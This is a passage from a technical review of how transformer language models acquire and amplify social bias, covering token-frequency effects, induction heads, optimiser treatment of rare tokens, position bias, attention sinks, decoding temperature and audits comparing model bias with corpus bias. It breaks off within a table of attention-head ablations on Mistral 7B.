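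Attention in Pythia thus became selective at about the time the models began to use context. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that frequent tokens build up a large lead beforehand. The early match between Pythia's query-key weights and corpus counts also matters less than it might seem, since those weights had almost no effect on the loss at that stage. But we can't tell from the spread of attention which tokens gained from it. The replacement also covered only the 1,000 most frequent tokens in the role of $s$, about 65 percent of positions. Extending it to 4,000 tokens, or 80 percent of positions, made no difference, but the rarest tokens still kept their own attention.

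### Induction heads

An induction head copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, using information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose an article mentions "Nurse Okafor" and the word "Nurse" appears again later. The previous-token head has already added to the vector at "Okafor" the information that "Nurse" came before it. At the second "Nurse", the induction head uses that information to attend to "Okafor" and raise its probability as the next word. This can happen even if "Okafor" rarely follows "Nurse" in the corpus, because the induction head uses the earlier mention in the article.

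Researchers find induction heads by feeding a model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much attention a head gives to the position just after that token's first occurrence. Three heads in GPT-2 scored 0.90 to 0.93 out of 1 on this test in Adler and colleagues' survey. Induction heads also departed far from their mean field, while the previous-token heads that feed them hardly did, because a head that always attends to the previous word is equivalent to a table of word pairs. In the smallest Pythia model, the correlation across 144 heads between induction score and departure from the mean field was indistinguishable from zero up to step 256. It was 0.37 at step 512 and peaked at 0.71 while induction heads were forming.

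Adler and colleagues then compared two ways of damaging the context in trained models. One replaced all attention with its mean field and the other shuffled the preceding tokens. The figures are average increases in loss:

| Prompt | GPT-2, averaged | GPT-2, shuffled | Gemma 2 2B, averaged | Gemma 2 2B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens | 9.19 | 7.09 | 14.01 | 5.03 |
| Five worked examples of a task | 9.90 | 5.86 | 18.02 | 6.33 |
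| Ordinary web text | 2.36 | 2.53 | 2.36 | 2.72 |
| Random tokens without repeats | −0.82 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.21 |

On ordinary text, a loss increase of 2.36 means that the probability of the correct token falls to about a tenth of its previous value. Gemma's loss also rose by 2.00 on random tokens, where the context holds nothing useful, so averaging must hurt predictions even when it removes no useful information. Shuffling doesn't have this problem, and it confirms that mature models depend heavily on the order of the preceding words.

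Skewed word frequencies may help a model learn to use context instead of relying on overall frequencies. Adler and colleagues credit Chan and colleagues (2022) with showing that three properties of the data affect whether a model learns from its context or stores answers in its weights. These are burstiness (an item appears several times close together and then not for a long while), large numbers of rare classes, and a distribution in which a few items are very common and most are rare. For example, a surname that fills one article and appears nowhere else is hard to memorise but easy to copy from a few lines above. In the later work on Pythia, the change depended on how much text a model had seen and hardly at all on its size. However, the problem that Niu and colleagues found with copying rare tokens remains, so this mechanism may be least effective for the tokens that most need it.

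### The average that remains

Using context doesn't erase the averages. Adler and colleagues took mature models and tried to predict the average vector of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at every layer. They started from the input embeddings and applied averaged attention and the model's own feed-forward networks, without running any text through the model. These are average cosine similarities between predicted and actual vectors, after subtracting the mean of all vectors:

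| Source of the attention pattern | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean field | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Co-occurrence within five words | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| None (each token on its own) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Qwen's low figure for co-occurrence comes from a numerical instability. Two Llama models fitted less well than the models in the table, because applying a feed-forward network once to an average vector is a poor approximation in their early layers. The mean field also depends on training, since it reflects how the finished model attends, so a figure of 0.91 doesn't mean word counts explain nine tenths of the geometry. Plain co-occurrence gets fairly close in the two smaller models, but so does leaving out the context altogether.

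A biased association can therefore remain in a word's average vector while having less influence on particular predictions. "Nurse" may stay closer to "she" than to "he" even in a model that reliably writes "he" once the text has introduced a male nurse. When the text doesn't indicate the nurse's gender, the average association can still make "she" the more likely prediction.

### The order in which embeddings pick up context

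Embeddings seem to capture simple statistics first and richer ones later. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) sorts these statistics by how many context words they involve. For the word "bank", order zero is what tends to follow it, order one is what tends to follow it when "river" is also in the context, and each higher order adds another context word.

They explain the sequence by the small size of the initial weights. In the embedding's gradient, each extra context word brings in another embedding as a factor. With $s$ as the typical size of an embedding entry, the contribution of order $m$ starts out smaller than that of order zero by roughly

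$$s^m$$

If $s$ is 0.01, order one starts at 1/100 the strength of order zero, and order two at 1/10,000. This disadvantage disappears as the embeddings grow. The derivation is for a simple feed-forward model and a single attention layer, both starting from small weights.

One of their artificial tasks shows the delay. The model adds two numbers and starts again from zero whenever the total reaches a limit, like hours on a clock. Each number therefore leads to every answer equally often, so order-zero statistics are the same for all of them. At first, the embeddings all turned in nearly the same direction and the model learned nothing. Later, the embeddings formed a ring and the model solved the task.

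Yao and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens. They compared the similarities among the embeddings of 200 frequent tokens with the similarities among those tokens' next-word statistics. The match rose quickly from near zero, peaked early in training and then declined to a stable level above zero. Order-one statistics predicted the later similarities well, even for tokens left out of the fitting. This predictive success is weaker evidence, because the researchers refitted the comparison at every stage of training, which let it adapt. The experiment also did not test how far rare tokens progress, since all 200 tokens were frequent.

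The theory implies that the embeddings of rare tokens develop more slowly, because one part of the update to a token's embedding is proportional to how often the token appears, multiplied by the attention it receives. In another artificial task, attention learned to ignore a group of irrelevant tokens, and their embeddings almost stopped changing.

### How optimisers treat rare tokens

How far rare tokens fall behind also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) reports that Kunstner and colleagues (2024) found that plain gradient descent learns rare classes slowly when a few classes dominate the data. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the direction of its gradient, doesn't have this problem. Adam behaves somewhat like sign descent because its rescaling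 also evens out step sizes, which helps explain why it works much better than plain gradient descent on language.

Kar's follow-up found that sign descent can push a rare token's score too low. Suppose a token appears once in every 100 batches of 1,000 tokens, and the model already predicts it at its true frequency of 0.00001. Each of the 99 batches without the token gives its score a push of −0.00001, for a total of −0.00099. The batch that contains it gives a push of 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.00099. Under plain gradient descent these pushes cancel, and the prediction stays correct. Sign descent takes 99 steps down and only one step up of the same size, so the score keeps falling.

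Adam lies in between. Its running estimate of gradient size jumps when the token appears, which shrinks the upward step, and then fades during the wait, which enlarges the downward ones. Kar solved the case of RMSProp, a close relative of Adam without momentum, for a token that appears at regular intervals. The model's probability settles at approximately this fraction of the true frequency:

$$\rho(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}\qquad\kappa=\frac{1-\beta_2}{q\,B}$$

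Here $q$ is the token's frequency, $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch, and $\beta_2$ controls how long past gradients influence the optimiser. In the example with $\beta_2=0.95$, $\kappa$ is 5 and the token ends up at 22 percent of its true frequency. With $\beta_2=0.999$, it ends up at 97.5 percent. The learning rate doesn't affect this endpoint, so training for longer or at a lower learning rate would not correct the shortfall.

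Kar tested the prediction on a small language model trained on artificial text with known probabilities. With Adam at $\beta_2=0.95$, the model typically gave the rarest tokens a probability only 7 percent as large as their frequency. This was lower than the formula predicts, because tokens that occur at random sometimes have very long gaps between appearances. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the figure was 94 percent. With plain gradient descent with momentum, it was 80 percent, and Kar attributes the shortfall to unfinished training.

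The effect is far smaller in pretraining, which uses much larger batches. Pythia's batches each contained 2.1 million tokens, so with $\beta_2=0.95$, $\kappa$ would exceed 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 42 million. Small-batch fine-tuning is more susceptible, and Kar leaves open whether anyone could measure the effect in a large model.

### Whether rare tokens catch up

If frequency effects fade only with more training, they may never fade for rare tokens, because developers may stop training once the average loss flattens, as Han and colleagues warn.

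The average can indeed hide late learning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss at individual positions in a fixed set of test texts, using more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. At most positions the loss stayed high, dropped within a fairly short period and then levelled off. They describe each drop with the curve

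$$\ell(t)\approx\ell_{\text{after}}+\frac{\Delta}{1+e^{\,r(t-\tau)}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the drop, $r$ its steepness and $\tau$ the time at its centre. Many positions had an early $\tau$ and progressively fewer had a late one, and rarer tokens tended to come later. The sum of all these steps is a smooth curve. If 1 percent of positions still have a drop of 5 ahead of them, the average loss has only 0.05 left to fall, which is easy to mistake for a plateau.

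Training choices that look good on average can also make models worse at predicting rare tokens. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compared models with vocabularies of different sizes. A larger vocabulary lowered the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and raised it on the rarest 20,000, but the average loss still fell. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a similar finding by Pinto and colleagues that weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step, disproportionately harms rare tokens, and that this harm doesn't show up in the average loss.

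Common tokens can get far more training signal than rare ones. *TIDE* (2026) derives limits on the total squared gradient that reaches a token's embedding. In its example, one token makes up 0.8 percent of the text, another is a million times rarer, and each batch has 16,384 tokens. By its formulas, the rare token's total is at most about 1/7,000 of the common token's, if the gradients are of similar size when each token appears. Adam partly makes up for this by rescaling the steps, but it doesn't give the rare token more training examples.

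So the objection holds for the rarest tokens, but it is much weaker for the registers, domains and dialects that matter most in debates about bias. Learning depends on the number of examples as well as their share of the corpus. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that two open models represented a factual relation in a simple, linear form only once its subject and object had appeared together often enough. A domain that makes up 1 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus still contains 150 billion tokens, half the total used in the longest run by Wang, Yang and colleagues. The model should learn the domain's common patterns well before training ends, though perhaps not its unusual names and facts.

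Developers can also change the training schedule. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave extra weight to training texts with many tokens that the model was about to learn, and the loss on test text fell 11 percent faster. They selected texts by when the model would learn the tokens, not by how rare the tokens were, but the same method could give the model more practice with tokens it would otherwise learn too late.

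A model usually learns overall word frequencies first, then what tends to follow each word, and only later the effect of the wider context. This order suggests that if learning stops too early, the model will rely on the patterns it learned first. For example, a model that has seen too few sentences about male midwives would tend to continue them as if they were about midwives in general.

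## The view that some skew does not come from the corpus

A perfectly balanced corpus could still produce a skewed model, so the corpus effects described so far (word counts, early updates and too little training on rare tokens) may not explain all of a model's skew. Random initial weights favour some tokens, the architecture gives some positions more influence, and the software that picks each word can exaggerate a small preference. All three effects are easy to mistake for amplification by attention.

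### Preferences in untrained models

A model can favour particular tokens before any training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave untrained models thousands of sequences of random tokens and recorded the most probable next token for each. Without any bias, each token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 would be the top prediction for about one in 50,000 sequences. In a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, one token was the top prediction for 5.2 percent of sequences of 64 tokens and 10.2 percent of sequences of 1,024. Changing the random seed (the number that determines the initial weights) changed which token was favoured, although the embeddings and output vectors stayed the same. The effect was far weaker in a small Llama-style model, where no token was the top prediction for more than 0.09 percent of sequences.

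These figures measure how often a token ranks first, which makes the preference look stronger than it is. In the smaller GPT-2 tested, the final vector has a length of about √768 and the entries of the output vectors have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.55. The highest of 50,000 such scores is about 2.3 above the average, which gives its token roughly nine times the average probability, or only about 0.02 percent. The same token can keep ranking first with such a small lead if the scores hardly change between contexts.

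Li and colleagues traced this lack of change to the feed-forward networks, which pass numbers through a function that treats positive and negative inputs differently. The simplest such function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. ReLU turns them into (1, 1) and (1, 0), whose similarity is 0.71. For long random vectors, the average similarity is 1/π, or 0.32, after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two. With a symmetric function, the average stays at zero.

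Attention then strengthens what the vectors have in common. Its weights are nearly equal in an untrained model, so it averages the vectors so far, which cancels their individual differences and keeps the shared part. For one simplified feed-forward layer followed by averaging over $T$ tokens, the expected similarity between two unrelated sequences is

$$\frac{T}{T+\pi-1}$$

This similarity is 0.32 for one token, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for 128. The final vector therefore points in much the same direction whatever the text, and the model keeps predicting the token whose output vector lies closest to that direction. In 12-layer models, attention alone produced no similarity between sequences, feed-forward networks alone produced 0.25, and the two together produced 0.46. So attention amplifies a skew here, but the skew comes from random weights, not from word frequency.

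There is modest evidence that these preferences survive training. Li and colleagues trained a model on OpenWebText and compared its final hidden layer with that of its untrained version, using random sequences as input. The correlations were small and overlapped with those for a model that started from another seed, but they were consistently higher. A statistical test based on this difference matched four trained models to their own initial weights. It found no match in the pairs they tried that combined a trained model with another model's initial weights, even though all four models had trained on the same text in the same order. The test also linked Llama 2 7B to Code Llama, which had trained on 500 billion further tokens. But Llama 2 was already trained before those tokens were added, so this result doesn't show that traces of random weights last at that scale.

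A trace that identifies a model may also not noticeably affect its output. The experiments measured hidden vectors on random input, and training updates, which follow observed minus predicted, work against any initial preference in the predictions. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that cross-entropy quickly reduces an initial imbalance between classes, but that the class ahead at the start stayed dominant under a loss that gave too little signal for improbable classes.

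Training several models on the same text from different seeds would help show which preferences come from the initial weights. Those preferences should change with the seed, while preferences that come from the corpus, or from how attention responds to it, should recur. The comparison should average differences or logarithms across seeds, since averaged ratios can mislead.

### Why the first and last tokens have more influence

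The causal mask in attention hides later positions from earlier ones, so every position can draw on the first token, but only the last position can draw on the last token. Stacking layers turns this into an advantage for early tokens, even if every position divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see.

In the phrase "The nurse said", after one layer of averaging, the vector at "said" is one third "The", one third "nurse" and one third "said". The vector at "nurse" is half "The", and the vector at "The" is still entirely "The". The second layer averages these three vectors at "said", which raises the share of "The" there to (1 + ½ + ⅓)/3, or 61 percent.

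| Layers | The | nurse | said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| 3, each keeping half of the old vector | 45% | 25% | 30% |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues at MIT, 2025) proves that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100 percent as the number of layers grows. The proof depends on the softmax, which never gives an available token a weight of exactly zero. Restricting each position to a window of recent tokens slows this convergence but doesn't stop it.

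Real transformers also keep part of each position's old vector. The last row of the table shows a simple version of this, in which the middle token has the least influence. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports the same U shape in untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 models. A pretrained Qwen2 still had it, and the ratio of influence between the most and least influential positions had grown from about 100 to about 1,000.

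Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, estimated how much of each vector a trained model's layers keep, and used this to predict the influence of every position. Across ten models with up to 176 billion parameters, the predictions misplaced influence by an average of 9 percent of the text's length, compared with 62 percent for a theory that considers only attention. For half of the models, the calculation used attention patterns that did not depend on what the text said. Both studies measured how sensitive a prediction is to each token, not how well a model retrieves a fact from that position.

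Positional encoding, the information a model uses about where tokens are, usually favours recent tokens. ALiBi, for example, lowers each attention score by a fixed amount $m$ per token of distance. With $m=0.5$, a token four places back has its score lowered by 2, which multiplies its weight relative to the current token by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. Han and colleagues prove that strengthening an encoding of this kind never reduces the share of attention on recent items. Wu and colleagues find that rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, has a similar but weaker effect.

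Over many layers, the mask and the encoding compete. In a network of $t$ attention layers with ALiBi, Wu and colleagues place the greatest influence at a distance of roughly

$$x^{*}=\frac{t}{e^{m}-1}$$

With $m=0.5$, this is about 15 tokens back for 10 layers and 31 for 20 layers. More layers move influence towards the start of the text, and a stronger encoding moves it towards the end.

### Attention sinks

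Trained models often give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Because a head's attention weights must sum to one, the head has to distribute all of its attention even when no token is useful to it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites work by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model that gave the first token 46.7 percent of its attention, averaged over layers. Adding a gate that lets a head output nothing cut this to 4.8 percent.

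Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads in which the first token received more than 30 percent of the attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99 percent of heads passed this threshold on ordinary text and 91 percent did on random tokens, so sinks don't depend on a meaningful or common first word. The figure was zero when the text was a single token repeated, because repeated tokens get identical vectors in this model and the first position is no different from the others.

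The same study found that the first token's value vector is unusually small, so the attention it receives adds little to the output. A large attention weight is therefore poor evidence of a large influence on the answer.

Sinks seem to depend on both the architecture and training. Li and colleagues point out that averaging $i$ independent vectors divides their variance by $i$. The first token has nothing before it to average with, so its vector stands out from the start. When they rescaled the output of attention to even out the variance, a small Llama-style model developed almost no sinks and predicted text about as well as before. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the first-token sink to a two-layer circuit that needs no information about meaning. But Gu and colleagues' models developed sinks only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, and the data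 and loss function affected where the sinks appeared. Rizwan and colleagues removed nearly all of the sink from a very small model by changing only its training objective.

An attention sink is easily mistaken for a preference for frequent words. Suppose a 20-token text begins with "the" and contains "the" and "nurse" twice each. If the first position gets 47 percent of the attention and the others share the rest equally, "the" gets 50 percent and "nurse" gets 6 percent. By Han and colleagues' measure, the amplification ratio is about 9, although the two words are equally frequent. Because common words often begin a text, the same error could recur across a whole corpus. If the extra attention moves to "nurse" when that word is put first, the cause is the position rather than the word.

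### Position bias that does come from data

Position bias can also come from the corpus. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the label of an item among eight labelled examples. They then tested the networks on pairs of sequences with identical items in two positions, changing only which position held the right label. When the answer had appeared equally often in every position during training, the networks still did better with early positions, and this bias grew with depth, but accuracy was not U-shaped. Accuracy was U-shaped when the answer in training was always either first or last and the network had a positional encoding. In MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025), Wu advises developers who know of a bias in their data to fine-tune the model as well as adjust its design.

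Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, reached a similar conclusion with lists of 64 random nouns. GPT-2 models that learned to recall a whole list tended to begin with its first items, while those that learned to recall only the last few items favoured recent ones. Training on both tasks together produced a U-shaped accuracy curve. T5, whose encoder reads the list without a causal mask, showed no preference for the beginning. Disrupting attention sinks also removed that preference but did not affect recall of the last few items.

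Position can create a skew between groups even if the corpus mentions them equally often. If writers usually put "men" before "women", a model that gives early tokens more influence may rely more on information about men. Reversing the order in a test prompt separates the effect of position from the effect of the words. To find out whether the position bias comes from the corpus, researchers would have to retrain the model on text where useful information is equally likely to appear anywhere.

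### How decoding turns 60/40 into 100/0

The step that turns a model's probabilities into words is called decoding. Software often divides the scores by a number called the temperature, $\tau$, before the final softmax, which changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Sampling settings can increase a skew without changing the model's weights. Suppose that in the training text, "he" follows "The professor said that" 60 percent of the time and "she" 40 percent, and that the model has learned exactly this split. At a temperature of 1, the generated text keeps it. At 0.5, the software squares both probabilities and rescales them, so "he" gets 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent, and "she" gets 31 percent. Always picking the most likely token produces "he" every time.

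But a low temperature doesn't always increase the overall skew. Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 90 percent after half of the prompts and 30 percent after the other half, which again averages 60 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 99 and 16 percent, for an average of 57. Always picking the most likely token gives 100 and 0 percent, for an average of 50, so the total is balanced even though each prompt always gets the same pronoun.

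Decoding and attention exaggerate differences with the same exponential, so generated text alone can't show which one caused the skew. Any measurement of amplification in a trained model should include the probabilities at a temperature of 1. If those are still 60/40, the extra skew comes from decoding, and changing the temperature will change it without retraining.

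## Whether trained models exceed the bias in their data, and whether attention is the cause

If a model reproduces the bias in its training text, its predictions should be as skewed as the text. If attention amplifies frequent patterns, the predictions should be more skewed than the text, and disabling the responsible heads should reduce the skew. Comparing the model's skew with the text's requires measuring both, but most studies of bias measure only the model.

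### 243 small models trained on Wikipedia

Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, trained different kinds of language model on the same text. Of their 243 models, 81 were n-gram models, which have no embeddings or attention. A 4-gram model, for example, predicts a word by counting which words followed the previous three in the corpus. The other 162 were transformers with 2, 4 or 6 layers and 4, 8 or 16 attention heads. Half of these used ordinary attention, and half used a sparse kind that ignores some tokens.

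Each model was trained on about 1.5 million Wikipedia sentences from 2018, 2020 or 2024. Kabir and colleagues also had GPT-4o write 1,000 stereotyped sentences, such as "Chefs are always yelling in the kitchen", and added none, 33 percent or 100 percent of them to the training text. Even in the "100 percent" models, these sentences made up only 0.07 percent of the text.

The test was CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other reverses or weakens it. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 percent means no overall preference. These are averages over the three years, and for transformers also over all combinations of layers and heads:

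| Model | Wikipedia only | 33% of stereotypes added | 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-gram, Kneser-Ney smoothing | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 6-gram, Kneser-Ney smoothing | 49% | 49% | 48% |
| 6-gram, Laplace smoothing | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Transformer, ordinary attention | 42% | 48% | 48% |
| Transformer, sparse attention | 47% | 49% | 51% |

Kabir and colleagues interpret the 26 percent score as a possible bias against stereotypes, or as instability. The scoring rule offers a simpler explanation. With Laplace smoothing, a 6-gram model gives every word the same probability after any five-word sequence that is absent from the corpus. Many test pairs must therefore tie, and the rule counts a tie as a choice against the stereotype. If half the pairs tied and the rest split evenly, the score would be 25 percent. Kneser-Ney smoothing breaks such ties by falling back on shorter sequences.

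Depth and the number of heads made no consistent difference. Their correlations with the bias score ranged from −0.24 to 0.28, and none was significant. The type of attention may have mattered a little. Kabir and colleagues consider sparse attention less biased because its scores are closer to 50 percent, but on plain Wikipedia the transformer averages were all below 50, so the sparse models chose the stereotype more often than the other transformers.

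Transformers picked up more of the added stereotypes than n-gram models did. Their scores rose by 4 to 6 points, while those of the n-gram models moved by about a point at most. An n-gram model can use a stereotyped sentence only where the test repeats some of its exact wording, whereas a transformer can apply what it learned to similar words. But embeddings and feed-forward networks contribute to this ability as well as attention. Somewhat larger GPT-2-style models, with 12 to 14 million weights, showed no rise, and their average score went from 51 to 49 percent.

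The size of the corpus mattered more than the share of stereotypes in it. When Kabir and colleagues mixed the 1,000 stereotyped sentences with only 1,000 neutral ones, the scores stayed low. The scores passed 50 percent only with far more neutral text, which suggests that a model must learn a lot of ordinary language before it can pick up a stereotype.

The results also varied with the year of the text. Transformers with ordinary attention averaged 34 percent on the 2018 text and 47 percent on the 2020 text, a change that Kabir and colleagues link to shifts in society, including the pandemic. But the three collections also differ in form, with sentences averaging 22, 29 and 15 words, so differences in text preparation could explain part of the change.

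None of this shows whether the models were more biased than their training data. Kabir and colleagues call a category amplified when it scores higher than other categories. Sexual orientation scored highest and nationality lowest. The n-gram models had the same highest and lowest categories, so attention isn't needed to produce that pattern. Kabir and colleagues also counted how often "he" and "she" words appear with occupations, and found male words over-represented with "doctor", "engineer" and "professor". But these counts and the CrowS-Pairs scores are in different units, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

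### Contradicting the notes is not amplifying them

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) more directly compared ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on hospital notes, with those notes. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted patient descriptions such as "Black female", hid one word, and compared the probability the model gave that word with the probability it gave when the patient was described as a white man. Of 32 significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes. For instance, "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men.

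Soetan classifies every such reversal as bias amplification, but under the usual definition it is the opposite. If a gap is 8 points in the data and −2 in the model, the amplification is −10 points. A model that doubled the gap to 16 points would have amplified it, but Soetan's method would record that as reflecting the notes. The 65.6 percent therefore measures how often the model reverses a gap found in the notes, and a model could amplify those gaps heavily and still score zero.

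The disagreement with the notes is itself uncertain, because the word counts behind it seem to be tiny. The audit's tables list only 17 significant differences, of which 16 compare a minority group with white patients. By the frequencies in the same paper, 13 of these 16 contradict the notes. But every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, which is what one occurrence in 2,100 tokens would give. "Agitated" appears at a rate of 4.62 for Black patients and 4.38 for white patients, and the first figure fits 6 occurrences in 13,000 tokens. With 5 occurrences, it would be lower than the rate for white patients. By this estimate, one occurrence more or less would remove 7 of the 13 contradictions. The paper also gives two sets of rates for "compliance", one higher for Black patients and the other higher for white patients.

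A deeper problem with the comparison is that Soetan took each patient's race from separate hospital records, while the model's clinical training used only the notes. If a note contains "refused" but doesn't mention that the patient is Black, the model can't learn anything from it about the two words together. ClinicalBERT also started from BERT, which had already been trained on books and Wikipedia, and the audit doesn't count that text. The better-supported contradictions, such as "refused" and "requested" for Black patients, could therefore come from the earlier corpus. Soetan's conclusion that the model generated most of its bias itself doesn't follow from these comparisons.

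### A small gap that does widen

In their study of automated scoring, Wang and colleagues measured the data and the model in the same unit, the share of answers with a top score. They trained BERT to score California eighth-graders' short answers to five science questions, repeating the training with ten random seeds. On every question, the gap between English language learners and other students was larger in the model's scores than in the human scores. The gaps grew by an average of 1.2 percentage points, or between 3.4 and 9.0 percent of their original size.

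They also split amplification into two kinds of error. Write $FP$ for the share of a group's answers that the model wrongly raises to the top score and $FN$ for the share that it wrongly marks down. Then

$$\text{amplification}=(FP_{\text{others}}-FN_{\text{others}})-(FP_{\text{learners}}-FN_{\text{learners}})$$

Suppose the model wrongly raises 4 percent of native speakers' answers and wrongly marks down 2 percent, a net gain of 2 points. For learners, it wrongly raises 1 percent and marks down 6 percent, a net loss of 5 points. The gap between the groups grows by 7 points. A model can make mistakes in both groups without amplifying the gap, as long as the net effect is the same for both.

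Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which lowers the average loss and so gives little weight to high-scoring learners. They made this worse on purpose by training on only 1 percent of the available training answers, which left somewhere between a handful and a couple of dozen high-scoring answers by learners. If low weight were the whole problem, adding 20 randomly chosen copies of those answers should have narrowed the gap. Copying helped on three questions and made the gap worse on two. Adding 20 new answers, which GPT-4o wrote by putting other students' content into learners' phrasing, worked better:

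| Question | No additions | 20 copies | 20 real answers | 20 generated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.31 | 0.50 |

The figures show amplification in percentage points. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Many of the differences are within the variation between seeds, so they don't establish a ranking of the remedies. They suggest that the model had too few varied examples of good answers by learners, and that training gave those few too little weight. The amplification is real, but it occurred in a classifier fine-tuned on very little data. Wang and colleagues didn't vary attention, so its part in the effect is unknown.

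### Changing the text and retraining

Comparing frequencies can't prove that the text caused a bias. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it did by editing the text and repeating part of the training. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They measured bias with WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." A model is biased if it correctly identifies which occupation the pronoun refers to more often when the pronoun fits the stereotype for that occupation.

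They picked sentences on which the model showed this bias, found the training documents that mention those occupations, and switched the stereotyped pronouns in them to the other gender. They then retrained the smaller model for 500 steps and the larger one for 150. The accuracy gap shrank in both models, for both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. They compared this with retraining on the unedited text, so the extra steps can't explain the change.

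The experiment shows that the pronouns around an occupation are a cause of the bias, but a parallel experiment with facts suggests they may not be the only one. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced all recent documents containing both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the models learned fewer of those facts. But their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half, which was up to 44 percent of the text in that stretch of training. Earlier text and indirect links could both make up for the missing documents, much as "ski" and "beach" kept the months in order.

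*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found a similarly loose match between training data and output in speech translation models. The data skewed masculine, and so did the models to some extent, but they didn't simply give each term the gender it most often had in the data. A model that pools similar words would behave like this. It could exceed the data's bias for some terms and fall short of it for others, while the overall lean still came from the corpus.

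### Heads that carry gender information

Researchers have also looked for bias inside trained models, often with methods derived from the one that *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020) applied to GPT-2. For example, a model may continue "The nurse said that" with "she", and replacing "nurse" with "man" makes "he" more likely. The researchers then run the original sentence again, but set one component, such as an attention head or a neuron, to the state it had in the sentence about the man. The resulting change in the pronoun's probability is that component's indirect effect.

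The heads with the largest effects were in the middle layers. In GPT-2 Medium, one of them attended directly from the pronoun to the occupation that fits the stereotype. *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), a survey, describes the effects as sparse, meaning that a small part of the network accounts for most of them, and notes that components can strengthen or suppress one another. *What Changed?* (2022), which used the same method as the earlier study, found that the neurons with the largest effects were concentrated in the first two layers, including the word embeddings. The layers containing the most important heads varied by model.

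These results are consistent with the embedding of "nurse" already encoding an association with women, and attention heads in later layers carrying that association to the position where the model predicts a pronoun. The heads would then transmit the bias but not necessarily enlarge it. Even a fair model would need heads that carry gender from "man" to "he". To show amplification, a study would have to compare the bias in a head's output with the bias in its input, or the model's final skew with the skew in the corpus, and mediation analysis makes neither comparison.

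### Switching heads off

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied Mistral 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They first recorded how often each head gave its highest attention to particular pairs of occupation and pronoun in WinoBias sentences. These patterns barely changed when the sentences were turned into multiple-choice questions, and the researchers suggest this may be why the model's biases didn't change much either. Because this is only a correlation, they tested for a cause by replacing the output of the most biased heads with its average value, which removes whatever those heads do in response to a particular sentence.

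| Heads replaced | Selection bias | Accuracy when the pronoun fits the stereotype | Accuracy when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 96.0% | 73.6% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 97.5% | 79.3% |
| 5 | 27.8% | 97.7% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 96.5% | 84.1% |
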